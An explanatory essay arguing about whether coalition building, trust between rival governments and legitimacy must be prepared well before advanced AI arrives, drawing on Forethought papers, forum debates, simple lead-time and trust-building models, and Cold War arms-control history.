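# Legitimacy, trust and relationships as preparation for advanced AI

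## The argument and the two objections it has to answer

Social preparation for advanced AI means building coalitions, channels between rivals and public acceptance before anyone needs them. Some writers on AI argue that this work has to start early because it has long lead times, where a lead time is the calendar time between starting to build something and being able to use it. They claim that these lead times will stay long however good the available advice becomes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists agreements to share power and repairs to slow-moving institutions among the things that are feasible only if people begin them before AI progress becomes very fast.

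An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does most AI research, so that decades of technical progress may happen in a few years. The case for expecting one rests mostly on growth rates. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that developers get about ten times more efficient each year at running a model of a given ability, and that the amount of hardware for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these would let the "population" of AI researchers grow 25-fold each year. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does only a small share of the work. But if AI and human effort were equal at the start of a year, the total would be about thirteen times larger by the end of it. The paper concludes that a century of technological progress could happen in under ten years, with mathematics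 and computer science speeding up more than fields such as drug development, where researchers must wait for slow experiments. The estimates date from March 2025 and assume that the trends hold.

By late 2026 some of this was visible inside AI companies. OpenAI reported in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that its research staff were running 3.1 workdays of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) for every workday of human labour. Before June the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. These figures count running time, and an agent may produce much more or much less in a day than a person does. The agents' success rate is a better guide. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October agents working without human help succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours,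 up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, so this is not yet an intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson of Forethought argued in the same month that the evidence now leading people to expect advanced AI sooner should also make them think an explosion more likely.

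An AI advisor is an AI system that can give analysis and strategic advice at or above the level of the best human experts. It might predict a policy's effects, draft a better regulation, or think through how to handle the intelligence explosion itself. If governments and citizens will soon have such advisors, it is fair to ask why anyone should work on the same problems now.

### The obsolescence objection

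Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, posed that question most sharply in *Which questions can't we punt?*, an essay published on the Effective Altruism Forum on 23 February 2026. ("Punt" here means to leave for later.) The forum is a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, and many of its readers choose their research topics partly based on arguments like this one.

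The essay starts from the premise that there are more open questions about AI strategy than people to work on them. At some point, AI assistance and growing human attention will enormously expand the capacity for this work. Research done today could then be orders of magnitude less valuable, unless it helps before that point or brings that point closer. So researchers should spend their time on the decisions people will face before then. Lizka defines this early period as ending a month or two after humanity's capacity for strategic research reaches a hundred times today's level. The essay's "eyeballed guess" is that this is about five years away, with a range of one and a half to fifteen.

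This means that a question about a late stage, such as how to divide up galaxies or what laws would let humans live alongside superintelligent agents, should wait by default, and a researcher needs a reason to take it up now. Lizka still recommends a quick first pass at many such questions, in case the judgement about what can wait is wrong. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the same logic with drug discovery. If AI is about to transform the field, a chemist who searches for drug candidates by hand today makes a difference only until the AI arrives, because its output will then far exceed the chemist's.

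The obsolescence objection is that work done now loses most of its value because later AI will do far more of it, and better. As one commenter on the essay worked out, how much this should change anyone's plans depends on how likely it is. Suppose research on some question is worth V if no flood of AI work follows, and less than a hundredth of V if one does. If the chance of the flood is p, the research is worth roughly (1 − p)V today. At p = 50% it loses half its value, and at 90% about nine-tenths. Losing half the value matters, but the best project on one topic is quite often more than twice as good as the best on another, so a 50% chance of obsolescence would not settle which topic to choose.

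The same commenter extended the calculation to a whole field. If the value of an extra unit of work on a topic is inversely proportional to the work already done on it, the best division of effort gives equally important topics shares proportional to 1 − p, where p is the chance of obsolescence. A topic with a 90% chance of obsolescence should then get a tenth of the effort given to an equally important topic with no such risk, which is much more than a token amount.

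A commenter defending the essay accepted the mathematics but disputed the probabilities. Someone living before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that there would be far more capacity for thinking about space strategy before anyone went to the moon, and for some questions about AI, confidence above 90% seems just as reasonable. The commenter still thought 90% hard to reach, because the best AI tools might be closed to outsiders, AI might become good at engineering well before it becomes good at conceptual work, or people might need the analysis earlier than expected, since ideas take time to spread. That last reason already concerns social preparation, because even a correct analysis can take years to gain enough support.

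Deferring the work also leaves open the question of who would do it. The introduction to *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*, an interview with an AI risk researcher, describes a narrow window in which enormous amounts of AI labour would have to shift from making AI smarter to tasks that include adapting political structures. None of the AI companies has committed to redirecting a specific amount.

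The essay does not tell people to put off coalition building. Lizka writes that coalitions and buy-in to certain ideas may last some way into the transition if they form early, and warns against assuming that everyone will be quick to defer to AI on strategy. The essay finds little case for working directly today on coups that only very strong AI would make possible, but says it may be important to build coalitions that will guard against them. It makes a similar point about space governance. On making deals with AI systems, it suggests asking how likely people are to regret not having built a coalition, and how long building one might take.

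Another commenter drew a firmer distinction, pointing out that strategy research is about as purely cognitive as work gets, while other kinds of preparation need other inputs and may face their own delays. The commenter's main example was monitoring and defence against biological threats, and another was coalition building. Putting off such work looks risky if later phases will move fast.

It seems right to read the objection as an argument about thinking. The formula still applies to social preparation, but p is now the chance that later AI will get the coalition built or the rival reassured in time, and a very large supply of good analysis does not by itself make that chance high. The claim that some of this work is hard to speed up needs its own argument, because people have also said "it takes time" about plenty of tasks that machines later did quickly.

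### The no-feedback objection

The second objection is three months older than the first and more pessimistic. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (Michael Dickens, 21 November 2025) discusses the problems that would remain even if developers solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. The remaining problems include misuse, the welfare of AI systems, permanent mass unemployment, the gradual loss of human influence, and the chance that humanity gets ethics wrong. The essay first called these "non-alignment problems"; Dickens changed the label in March 2026.

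The usual response to such problems is to write a research agenda and fund people to work through it. Dickens thinks this will fail if transformative AI arrives within a decade. Researchers have "no idea how much progress" they are making on these problems or how much work remains. Philosophers have made little progress on some comparable problems in 300 years, so another ten years are unlikely to be enough. There are also several such problems, failure on any one could be catastrophic, and most lines of research address only one.

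The general form of the no-feedback objection is that people can't steer work on distant problems because they can't tell whether it is making progress. An engineer whose bridge sags knows to change the design, but someone who has spent ten years on a theory of moral status for AI may be nearly finished or may have gone wrong in the first month, and may be unable to tell which.

The two objections are in tension. Dickens argues that philosophy is exceptionally hard to train AI on because nobody knows how to judge the best of it, which also makes it hard to fund sensibly. Experts can tell that Kant is better than an undergraduate, but it is less clear that they can tell whether Kant is better than Hume. If that is right, AI may be slowest to take over the work where human progress is hardest to see, so the obsolescence objection is weakest where the no-feedback objection is strongest. One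 commenter disagreed, arguing that an AI system powerful enough to worry about would almost by definition do philosophy better than people do now, even if philosophy were among its weaker subjects.

Dickens was writing about research and did not object to social preparation. The essay weighs four alternatives: research into which approach to take, a pause in frontier AI development, building human-level AI first and using its help, and steering superintelligent AI towards solving the problems itself. Dickens prefers the pause but openly doubts whether it is achievable or would even help. If the plan is to build human-level AI first and then stop, the best thing to do today would be to prepare for the stop. That almost certainly means social preparation, because a global pause needs governments that believe one another's promises and publics that will accept the sacrifices.

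So the no-feedback objection might also undermine the kind of work its author ends up relying on. One reader, who was researching inequality and the concentration of power, replied that they too wanted a global pause but had "no idea" what one individual could do to bring it about, whereas the research at least suggested some actions that might help. Another commenter agreed that the community had too many researchers and too few people doing other things, but added that many of the other things people had in mind were probably not very useful either. Neither essay offers evidence on how well coalition builders and diplomats can measure their progress.

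### Trust, legitimacy and coalitions

Both objections are about analysis, so a good deal depends on how social preparation differs from it.

Trust is willingness to depend on another party's future conduct without being able to force it. Government officials could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observes that they choose their advisers in significant part for personal acquaintance, loyalty and shared ideology. These choices make more sense if officials need more than information from their advisers. An official who cannot check the work has to decide whom to rely on when things go wrong, and a better memo from a stranger does not help with that decision.

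The problem is harder between rival governments, since each has reason to suspect the other's best arguments. Diplomats distinguish Track I, official talks between governments, from Track II, unofficial talks between experts and former officials. Such talks might produce an incident channel, an agreed line through which two governments tell each other about serious AI accidents or misuse. An AI advisor could draft the protocol for one in an afternoon, but that wouldn't ensure that either government believed the first message it received.

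A body or decision has legitimacy when people, including those who dislike the result, accept that it has the right to be obeyed. Deep legitimacy includes what political scientists call diffuse support, which is lasting goodwill towards an institution that does not depend on agreeing with its latest decision. Few organisations know more than OpenAI about how fast AI is starting to improve itself, yet the company wrote in September 2026 that whether and how to proceed must depend on "informed democratic choices", as well as on its ability to preserve human control. OpenAI has obvious reasons to say so, but it is right to distinguish expertise from legitimacy. Its staff or models might work out exactly the right pace for AI development, and a public that had no part in the decision could still refuse to accept it. A forum post called *what would adults in the room know about ai risk* separates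 the questions AI can answer well from those that people ought to answer for themselves, and any questions in the second group would remain there even if AI improved.

A coalition is a set of separate groups that work together over time toward a shared political result. Dickens gives the example of factory farming, which persists even though moral philosophers are close to a consensus that it is wrong. The philosophical question is about as settled as such questions get, but there is no large enough coalition of voters, farmers, retailers and legislators who want the same change and will keep working for it after the first defeat.

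Sometimes an analysis matters less than the meetings that produce it. Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* proposed software that would supply scenario planning on demand. A commenter with experience of scenario planning objected that, although the written scenarios are useful, much of the value comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future together. Software that produced the scenarios without the meeting would save a great deal of time but might lose most of the benefit.

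These examples show that analysis is not enough, but the case for starting social preparation now depends on two further claims. The first is that preparation done today will still be useful in five or ten years. Officials change jobs and goodwill fades, and once capable AI advisors exist, a government in a hurry might be able to use them to win the same trust, consent and allies in a few weeks. The second is that the people doing this work can tell whether it is succeeding while there is still time to do something else. A coalition that takes a decade to build is a poor choice if nobody can tell in the third year whether it is forming.

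## Why some preparation cannot be sped up by better thinking

People worried about existential risks (dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) were asking when to work on reducing them long before AI advisors seemed close. Toby Ord, then a philosopher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, described five factors that make an hour of this work more or less valuable depending on the year it is done in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). One favours waiting and four favour starting early.

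The reason to wait is nearsightedness, meaning that distant risks are hard to see clearly. Somebody who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safe may learn afterwards that a different risk mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. People who start later can see the problem better and choose their work more accurately. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. One reason was that people might later build tools that made the research easier, which is an early version of the obsolescence objection.

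The other four factors favour working early. Course setting means checking whether an effort is heading in the right direction, and the earlier a mistake is corrected, the fewer years are wasted. Self-improvement covers anything that makes a person or organisation lastingly more capable. Ord includes political influence here, provided it needs little upkeep. Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. In movement building, Ord's main example, one early hour could produce a hundred later ones, though growth levels off once the people who are easiest to interest have joined. Serial depth matters when a job has stages that must be done in order, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next.

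Most social preparation falls under self-improvement and growth. Influence, advocates and money are useful against many dangers, so misjudging which danger matters most does less harm. Ord therefore recommended building them first and leaving most specific research for later. He thought early growth or course setting could plausibly be worth ten times as much as ordinary work. That figure and the tenth are both guesses with no data behind them.

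The essay gives less support to the claim that diplomacy has to start many years ahead. That claim rests on serial depth, the factor Ord was least certain about. The business examples Ord knew of involved a couple of years at most. The upkeep condition is also a problem, because a friendship with a minister or an alliance of unions and churches needs a lot of upkeep.

In January 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum reopened Ord's essay for comments, with a poll on whether its community should have invested more in growth over the past decade, at the expense of research. One reader said yes, because the community still had less talent and power than it needed to tackle big problems. A commenter in 2014 had warned that a movement needs something to form around, and that people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about it. A few comments aren't enough to settle the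 question, but the warning also applies to coalitions, since potential partners will want to know what they are joining.

### Lags, terms of office and precedents

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask which problems people can leave to an aligned superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human). They agree that some problems can wait, and they see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which will probably come late. Other problems may come before a superintelligence exists to help. For example, somebody might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and would then also control the better systems that came afterwards.

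Some solutions are also slow to put in place. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would necessarily speed this up much. Politicians and chief executives usually serve for years, and finding a replacement can take months or years more. Better advice doesn't bring a fixed election date forward, so the people who hold these posts when an intelligence explosion begins may hold them through most of it. They will rely partly on what they already know and believe, and they may be unable to learn the background once events are moving fast.

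An ordinary delay does more harm when technology changes fast. In their paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 running at ten times its real speed, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real decisions, wrote that a 24-hour limit would probably have led to a course "quite different and filled with far more risks". MacAskill and Moorhouse expect something harder to manage than this uniform speed-up, because technology would accelerate and human deliberation mostly would not. If a century of progress fits into a decade, negotiators who spend three years on a treaty will see about thirty years of technical change before they finish, and the weapons they had in mind at the start might be obsolete.

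Another reason to begin early is that the first rules in an area set precedents that tend to last. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite autonomous weapons, where the norms governments set now could affect how many drones armies build later. They also cite outer space, where they expected major new agreements by around 2027. The last significant agreement there has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged.

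The talks on autonomous weapons have since shown how hard it can be to set a precedent. The 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, met in Geneva for a week in November 2026. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the US then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). Because the convention's members decide by consensus, Russia could block formal negotiations all week, and delegates had to talk informally. They announced a deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) reports that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The countries instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. A group of government experts will report back in 2028.

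Better analysis probably would not have changed the outcome much, because the dispute was over what governments would accept. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. An AI advisor could have quickly supplied a hundred alternative drafts, but Russia could still have vetoed all of them.

The week in Geneva also complicates the case for starting early. Stanciuc reports that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria wanted rules but softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Starting early gives people more time to win consent, but they may still fail. The consensus rule also causes part of the delay. Willing governments could negotiate elsewhere without it, though a treaty that Russia and the US didn't join would be worth much less.

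### How much time better thinking can save

A simple formula shows how delays of this kind limit what an AI advisor can do. Let L be a project's lead time today, and let c be the share of that time which goes on thinking, such as research, forecasting and drafting. If AI makes the thinking s times faster and changes nothing else, the new lead time is

L′ = L[(1 − c) + c/s]

Computer engineers use the same relation, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program will run when they can speed up only part of it.

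Suppose that a project takes 60 months and that AI makes thinking 100 times faster. All the numbers in this example are invented. If thinking takes up 40% of the time, AI cuts it from 24 months to about a week, but the project still takes about 36 months because the other work is no faster. If thinking takes up 95% of the time, only three months of other work remain, and the project takes under four months. The table gives the new lead time in months for a few more cases.

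| Share of lead time that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38 | 36 | 36 |
| 70% | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| 95% | 9 | 4 | 3 |

Past a certain point, making advisors smarter or faster hardly helps. In the first row, going from thinking 10 times faster to 100 times faster saves two months, and making the thinking instant saves only about another week.

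The share c is a share of calendar time, so it includes only the thinking that the rest of the project has to wait for. If an analyst writes a report while everyone is waiting for an election anyway, writing it faster doesn't shorten the project.

The formula can also show when it is safe to wait. Suppose capable advisors will arrive in four years and the world will need a finished agreement in six. People who start today have 72 months for a 60-month job. People who wait for the advisors have 24 months, and with thinking 100 times faster they will finish in time only if thinking makes up at least 61% of the original 60 months. Two people who agree on every date could still disagree about whether to start now if one puts the share of thinking, c, at 40% and the other at 80%.

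Neither Ord nor MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate this share, and it would be hard to measure. A historian could go through the record of an old treaty and separate the months spent waiting for analysis from those spent waiting for a parliament, but a government that asks for another study may want the answer or may just want to delay the decision.

The speed-up s is also a guess, and it depends on whether officials can use the models as well as on how good the models are. When *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* came out in March 2025, civil servants in sensitive parts of the US and British governments could not easily use the best public models. An official who can't use the AI advisor gets no speed-up, so s is 1. Changing procurement rules and getting officials used to AI advice also take time, so even a plan to rely on later AI needs some early preparation.

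### Could AI speed up the human part as well?

The formula assumes that AI leaves the human part of the work as slow as before, which is its weakest point. Let h be the factor by which AI speeds up that part:

L′ = L[(1 − c)/h + c/s]

In the example where thinking takes up 40% of the time, doubling the speed of the human part cuts the project from 36 months to 18, and if AI makes that part four times faster, the project takes nine. So the case for starting early depends much more on h, the speedup of the human part, staying near 1 than on how clever the advisors are.

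MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to think that h could be well above 1. AI diplomats might broker deals that rivals now miss because talks cost too much or because human negotiators can process only limited information. Negotiators also withhold information that would weaken their position. Two AI delegates could share it, work out a deal, report only the deal and forget the rest. Monitoring that protects privacy could let states check that others are keeping an agreement. Researchers have also begun experiments on AI mediation and persuasion.

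The value of h could also fall below 1. The same paper warns that people may become more stubborn as AI gets better at arguing for any view, and that leaders may struggle to choose between conflicting advice when events are complicated and move fast. If each side's AI finds forty objections to every draft, the people settling them may need longer than before. With h at 0.8, the 36-month project would take 45 months.

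A single h is too simple because the human part includes very different kinds of delay. AI can arrange and translate meetings and prepare people for them, so logistical delays could shrink a lot. A legislature can shorten its own timetable in an emergency, with or without AI. Seeing whether a rival keeps a promise for a year takes a year, although better monitoring might make that year's evidence more convincing. Where a government doesn't want an agreement, as in Geneva, it makes little sense to talk of a lead time. AI seems likely to shorten social preparation considerably, but by much less than it shortens analysis.

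### A deal that only works before anyone has won

Some opportunities disappear once people know how events will turn out, even if the work is quick. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the US and China agreeing in advance that whichever wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They call this a veil-of-ignorance opportunity, after the philosophical idea of choosing rules before you know your place under them. In their example, a country values a guaranteed 20% of power and resources more than a 20% chance of all of it.

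A guaranteed 20% of the power and a 20% chance of all of it give the country the same share on average. The guarantee is better only if returns diminish, meaning each extra slice of power is worth less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of a share is its square root, so all the power is worth 1. Then a sure 20% is worth about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2. The country should accept any guaranteed share above 4%, because the square root of 0.04 is 0.2. Its rival also gains, because a sure 80% is worth about 0.89 to it, while an 80% chance of everything is worth 0.8.

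The room for a deal shrinks as the likely winner becomes clearer. The table uses the same assumption to show the smallest guaranteed share each side would accept and what remains to bargain over.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Favourite's minimum | Underdog's minimum | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

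A deal that both sides want can still fail once one of them wins, because the winner gains by breaking it. If they agree on an 80–20 split, breaking the promise would raise the favourite's payoff from 0.89 to 1 if it wins, or the underdog's from 0.45 to 1 if it wins instead. Both governments can see this when they sign, so neither has much reason to rely on the deal unless something will hold the winner to it.

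MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that making such promises credible is very challenging, and suggest that AI could help. But both sides would need to have the enforcement system in place, and trust it, before either won. A system that only a superintelligence could design would probably come too late, and the winner would be designing it.

Leaders may also not see diminishing returns to power. A second billion dollars is worth less to most people than the first, but a country with a fifth of the world's military power may be unable to protect that fifth from a rival with the rest. If the value of a share is its square instead of its square root, a sure 20% is worth 0.04 while a 20% chance of winning everything is still worth 0.2, so the weaker country would rather race. A deal that gives each side things it can keep safely, such as secure borders and a share of new wealth, therefore looks more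 promising than one that divides military power.

The same reasoning applies inside a country. Almost everyone in the US might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. But people who later come to expect that power for themselves will have a reason to resist limits on it. Other kinds of bargaining power also expire. AI researchers, for example, will lose influence when companies no longer need them.

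### How much to discount slow work

Nobody knows c, h or the date when capable advisors will arrive, so anyone considering a slow project has to discount it for several risks. Almost twelve years after writing the timing essay, Ord worked out in a comment on *Which questions can't we punt?* that a 50% chance of obsolescence halves the value of a piece of work.

The commenter who disputed Ord's probabilities also disliked treating the risk as a "haircut" on a project's value. The commenter argued that if the work matters only in futures where AI help does not arrive in time, people should picture those futures and ask how much they could achieve in them. Such futures look worse than the others, but the commenter was unsure whether effort would achieve more there. People could also work on getting the help to arrive in time. Ord agreed that picturing those futures was technically the right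 method, but found it easier to apply when carrying out a project than when choosing one. In social preparation, this method could change how the work is designed. For example, an incident channel built for a future without good AI advice has to be simple enough for tired officials to use on their own.

Ord had earlier added a related argument to the 2014 essay, crediting Owen Cotton-Barratt. If a danger arrives sooner than expected, fewer people will have worked on it, so each extra hour of work will have counted for more. This is a reason to do more direct work early, as a hedge. But it favours work that produces results quickly, since a coalition that takes ten years to build is no help against a danger that arrives in three.

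In the March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord considers the risk that AI transforms the world before a slow project pays off. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range running from 3 to 100 years ahead, and Ord puts the chance of it arriving within five years at about one in five. A book or coalition that needs five years to have an effect therefore keeps about 80% of its expected value, or half for someone who thinks the chance is 50%.

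Ord guesses that if your best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be your best option about half the time after you allow for AI timelines. One of Ord's examples of a slow project that succeeded is Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Ord and MacAskill launched it in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have joined. That shows how much a slow project can achieve, but a founder's own success is weak evidence of how often such projects work. Ord also advises people planning for later dates to rely less on the specifics of today's world, which is a reason to build channels between institutions instead of between particular officials.

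The risk of being too late and the risk of being unnecessary combine. Suppose a coalition has a 20% chance of being ready too late and, if it is ready in time, a 50% chance that later AI would have got it built anyway. Its expected value falls to 40% of what it would be without these risks, so to be the better choice it would have to be more than two and a half times as valuable, before counting these risks, as a project with neither.

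## How rivals come to trust each other, and what the Cold War shows

Rival governments spend much of the time needed to build trust finding out whether the other side keeps its word. Promises help little, because a government that plans to cheat will make the same promises as one that doesn't. Actions are better evidence when they put the government taking them at a disadvantage or at risk. A country that pulls troops back from a border makes itself slightly less safe, which gives its neighbour some reason to doubt that it is planning an attack.

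In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd offers a theory of such gestures and applies it to the last Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. His central result is that two trustworthy sides can reassure each other if trustworthy governments will take bigger risks than untrustworthy ones to reach mutual cooperation.

An example with invented numbers shows why the size of the risk matters. Suppose an honest government would gain 10 from lasting cooperation, a dishonest one would gain 3 from having its rival believe it, and each thinks a friendly gesture has a 40% chance of working. If the gesture fails, the government loses whatever it put at risk. The honest government should then risk up to 6.7, and the dishonest one only up to 2. Both would make a gesture that risks 1, so the rival couldn't use it to tell them apart, and neither would make one that risks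 8. A gesture that risks 4 is convincing because only the honest government would make it. But if the dishonest government stood to gain 12 instead of 3, it would copy any gesture the honest one was willing to make, so no gesture would reassure the rival.

Scholars disagree about how often a gesture of the right size exists. Offensive realists hold that states have to assume the worst about each other, so they expect conflict even between states that mean no harm. Others think two well-meaning states should always be able to find a gesture large enough to be believed and small enough to be safe. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in the laboratory partly because there was so little evidence on the question.

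### How many cooperative acts it takes

Trust usually builds up over several acts. Let p be the chance, before any of them, that a rival is acting in good faith. Suppose that a good-faith rival always cooperates and that a bad-faith rival does so with probability q each time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, then gives

chance of good faith after n cooperative acts = p / (p + (1 − p)qⁿ)

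The table starts from a p of 30%.

| Cooperative acts so far | q = 0.95 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 31% | 42% | 81% |
| 2 | 32% | 54% | 98% |
| 4 | 34% | 77% | over 99% |
| 6 | 37% | 90% | over 99% |

If the probability q that a bad-faith rival would do the same thing is 60%, it takes six acts to pass 90% confidence. Verification can lower q, because a government with something to hide is much less likely to agree to an act that inspectors can check. If it lowers q to 10%, two acts are enough. If each act takes a year to arrange and observe, verification shortens the process from six years to two. AI would therefore save more time here by improving verification than by speeding up analysis.

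Verification also matters more than initial goodwill. A government that starts out 5% confident of its rival's good faith needs eleven acts when q is 0.6, but three when q is 0.1.

One unrealistic assumption is that honest governments always manage to cooperate. Ministries delay, and officials who dislike a policy obstruct it. Suppose a good-faith rival cooperates only 90% of the time. With q at 0.6, it now takes eight cooperative acts for confidence in the rival's good faith to pass 90%. A single failure divides the odds of good faith by four, and it takes four more cooperative acts to make up the loss.

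### A rival who is willing to wait

The formula also assumes that q stays the same from one act to the next. A patient deceiver cooperates until the stakes are high enough to make betrayal worthwhile. For such a rival, q is close to 1 in the early rounds, so cooperation in those rounds is almost no evidence of trustworthiness. A government that assumed a q of 0.6 would reach 90% confidence after six rounds, and might then agree to something with high enough stakes for the deceiver to betray it.

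One defence is to start small. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* models two partners who are unsure of each other and who begin with low stakes, then raise them over time. It soon becomes clear which partners are honest, and two honest ones can end up cooperating however pessimistic they were at first. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, gives the example of arms treaties, which countries usually agree in phases because a huge agreement made quickly would be disastrous for a country that kept to it while the other cheated.

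How fast the stakes can safely rise depends on how patient the rival is. Suppose the rival values a gain one round from now at d times the same gain today, and the stakes grow by a factor of g each round. To a cheat, betraying one round later is worth dg times as much as betraying now, so the cheat is better off betraying early only if dg is less than 1. If d is 0.5, the stakes can almost double each round and grow tenfold in four rounds. If d is 0.9, they can grow by only about 11% a round, and the same increase takes about 22 rounds. This calculation leaves out what the cheat earns by cooperating in the meantime, and those earnings make waiting more attractive.

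Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) had people play a prisoner's dilemma twice. In this game each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Starting with smaller stakes can raise cooperation, as long as the second round's stakes are not too much larger. In an intelligence explosion the stakes might jump without anyone choosing to raise them, because a lead of a few months could come to matter as much as a lead of years does now. A rival that had behaved well for a decade might then have its first good reason to cheat.

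China's part in the Pugwash conferences, meetings of scientists from both sides of the Cold War, may be a real case of patient deception. Chinese scientists took part until 1964, the year China tested its first nuclear weapon. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) discusses the historian Gordon Barrett's charge that China used the meetings to obscure its nuclear ambitions. The Communist Party chose the Chinese delegates, told them what line to take and questioned them when they came home. John Krige, a reviewer in the forum, objects that Barrett has no evidence that the other delegates were fooled, and adds that other governments had strategies too.

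Whoever is right, a government gives up very little by attending a conference or answering a routine hotline test. Honest and dishonest rivals would both do these things, so q is close to 1. If the Pugwash meetings built trust between governments, they probably did it by leading to steps that required governments to give up more.

### Pugwash and the treaties of 1963 and 1972

In March 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test fell on a Japanese fishing boat. Everyone on board became ill and one sailor died. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto, also signed by Albert Einstein, calling for dialogue between East and West. In 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash. They came as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, which makes the meeting an early example of Track II diplomacy.

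Six years after that first meeting, the US, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The evidence that Pugwash helped is thin. Krige suggests that historians should look at whether Pugwash's warnings about fallout affected the treaty, and notes that the US State Department's short history links the treaty's origins to public attention to fallout. But that would be influence through public opinion rather than trust between governments. Lodovica Clavarino, another reviewer, thinks Pugwash's effect on policy is probably the hardest question to assess, and that the historians under review were perhaps wise not to tackle it fully.

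The governments made the larger sacrifices. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev stopped nuclear tests in 1958 without waiting for the US, and President Eisenhower joined the pause five months later. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, write that this helped lead to the 1963 treaty. The treaty banned the kinds of test that governments could most easily detect from a distance, but underground tests stayed legal because the two sides couldn't agree on how to check for them. American opponents of a ban exaggerated how well the Soviets could muffle an explosion in a deep cavern, and Soviet officials distrusted the American demand for many inspections each year.

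There is more evidence about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited defences against missiles. In the late 1960s American physicists told senior Soviet physicists that such defences were futile, because an attacker could beat them with fairly simple countermeasures. They also thought the defences would lead each side to build more missiles to get through. Jeremy Stone, who became executive director of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), went to Moscow five times to argue for a treaty. Von Hippel (2013), in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, says these discussions helped lay the treaty's foundation. Matthew Evangelista, who introduced the review forum, adds that Soviet participants in Pugwash did not at first accept that peace depended on each side being able to retaliate, and that the Americans worked hard to persuade them.

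The ABM Treaty came 15 years after the first Pugwash meeting but only a few years after Stone's first trip. If this account is right, the physicists mainly changed the Soviet Union's view of its own interests. That is closer to analysis than to building trust, and an AI advisor might do some of it faster. Still, Stone needed five trips, and it isn't clear that one would have been enough if he had brought a better paper.

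### The seismic stations of 1986

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence system that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. A group of Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) to ask whether American scientists had changed their minds about missile defence. The FAS replied that it had not, and in November it sent a delegation to Moscow. Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist who often visited Princeton, chaired the Soviet group. Frank von Hippel, then chairman of the FAS, learned only later that Velikhov was also advising Gorbachev.

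Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and stopped Soviet nuclear tests that August. The Reagan administration refused to join, arguing among other things that nobody could verify a halt. At a conference in Copenhagen in October, Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that a private organisation might be willing to check that the Soviets weren't testing.

In May 1986 von Hippel and Velikhov held a workshop in Moscow. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that American and Soviet scientists jointly run earthquake-measuring stations around both countries' nuclear test sites. The NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed an agreement on 28 May. By 9 July the first station was in place in Kazakhstan, about 200 km from the Soviet test site.

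Von Hippel thinks this speed was critical. Gorbachev had Velikhov brief the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, and many members disliked such one-sided openness. When Gorbachev wondered whether to let the project continue, Velikhov replied that the Americans had already arrived.

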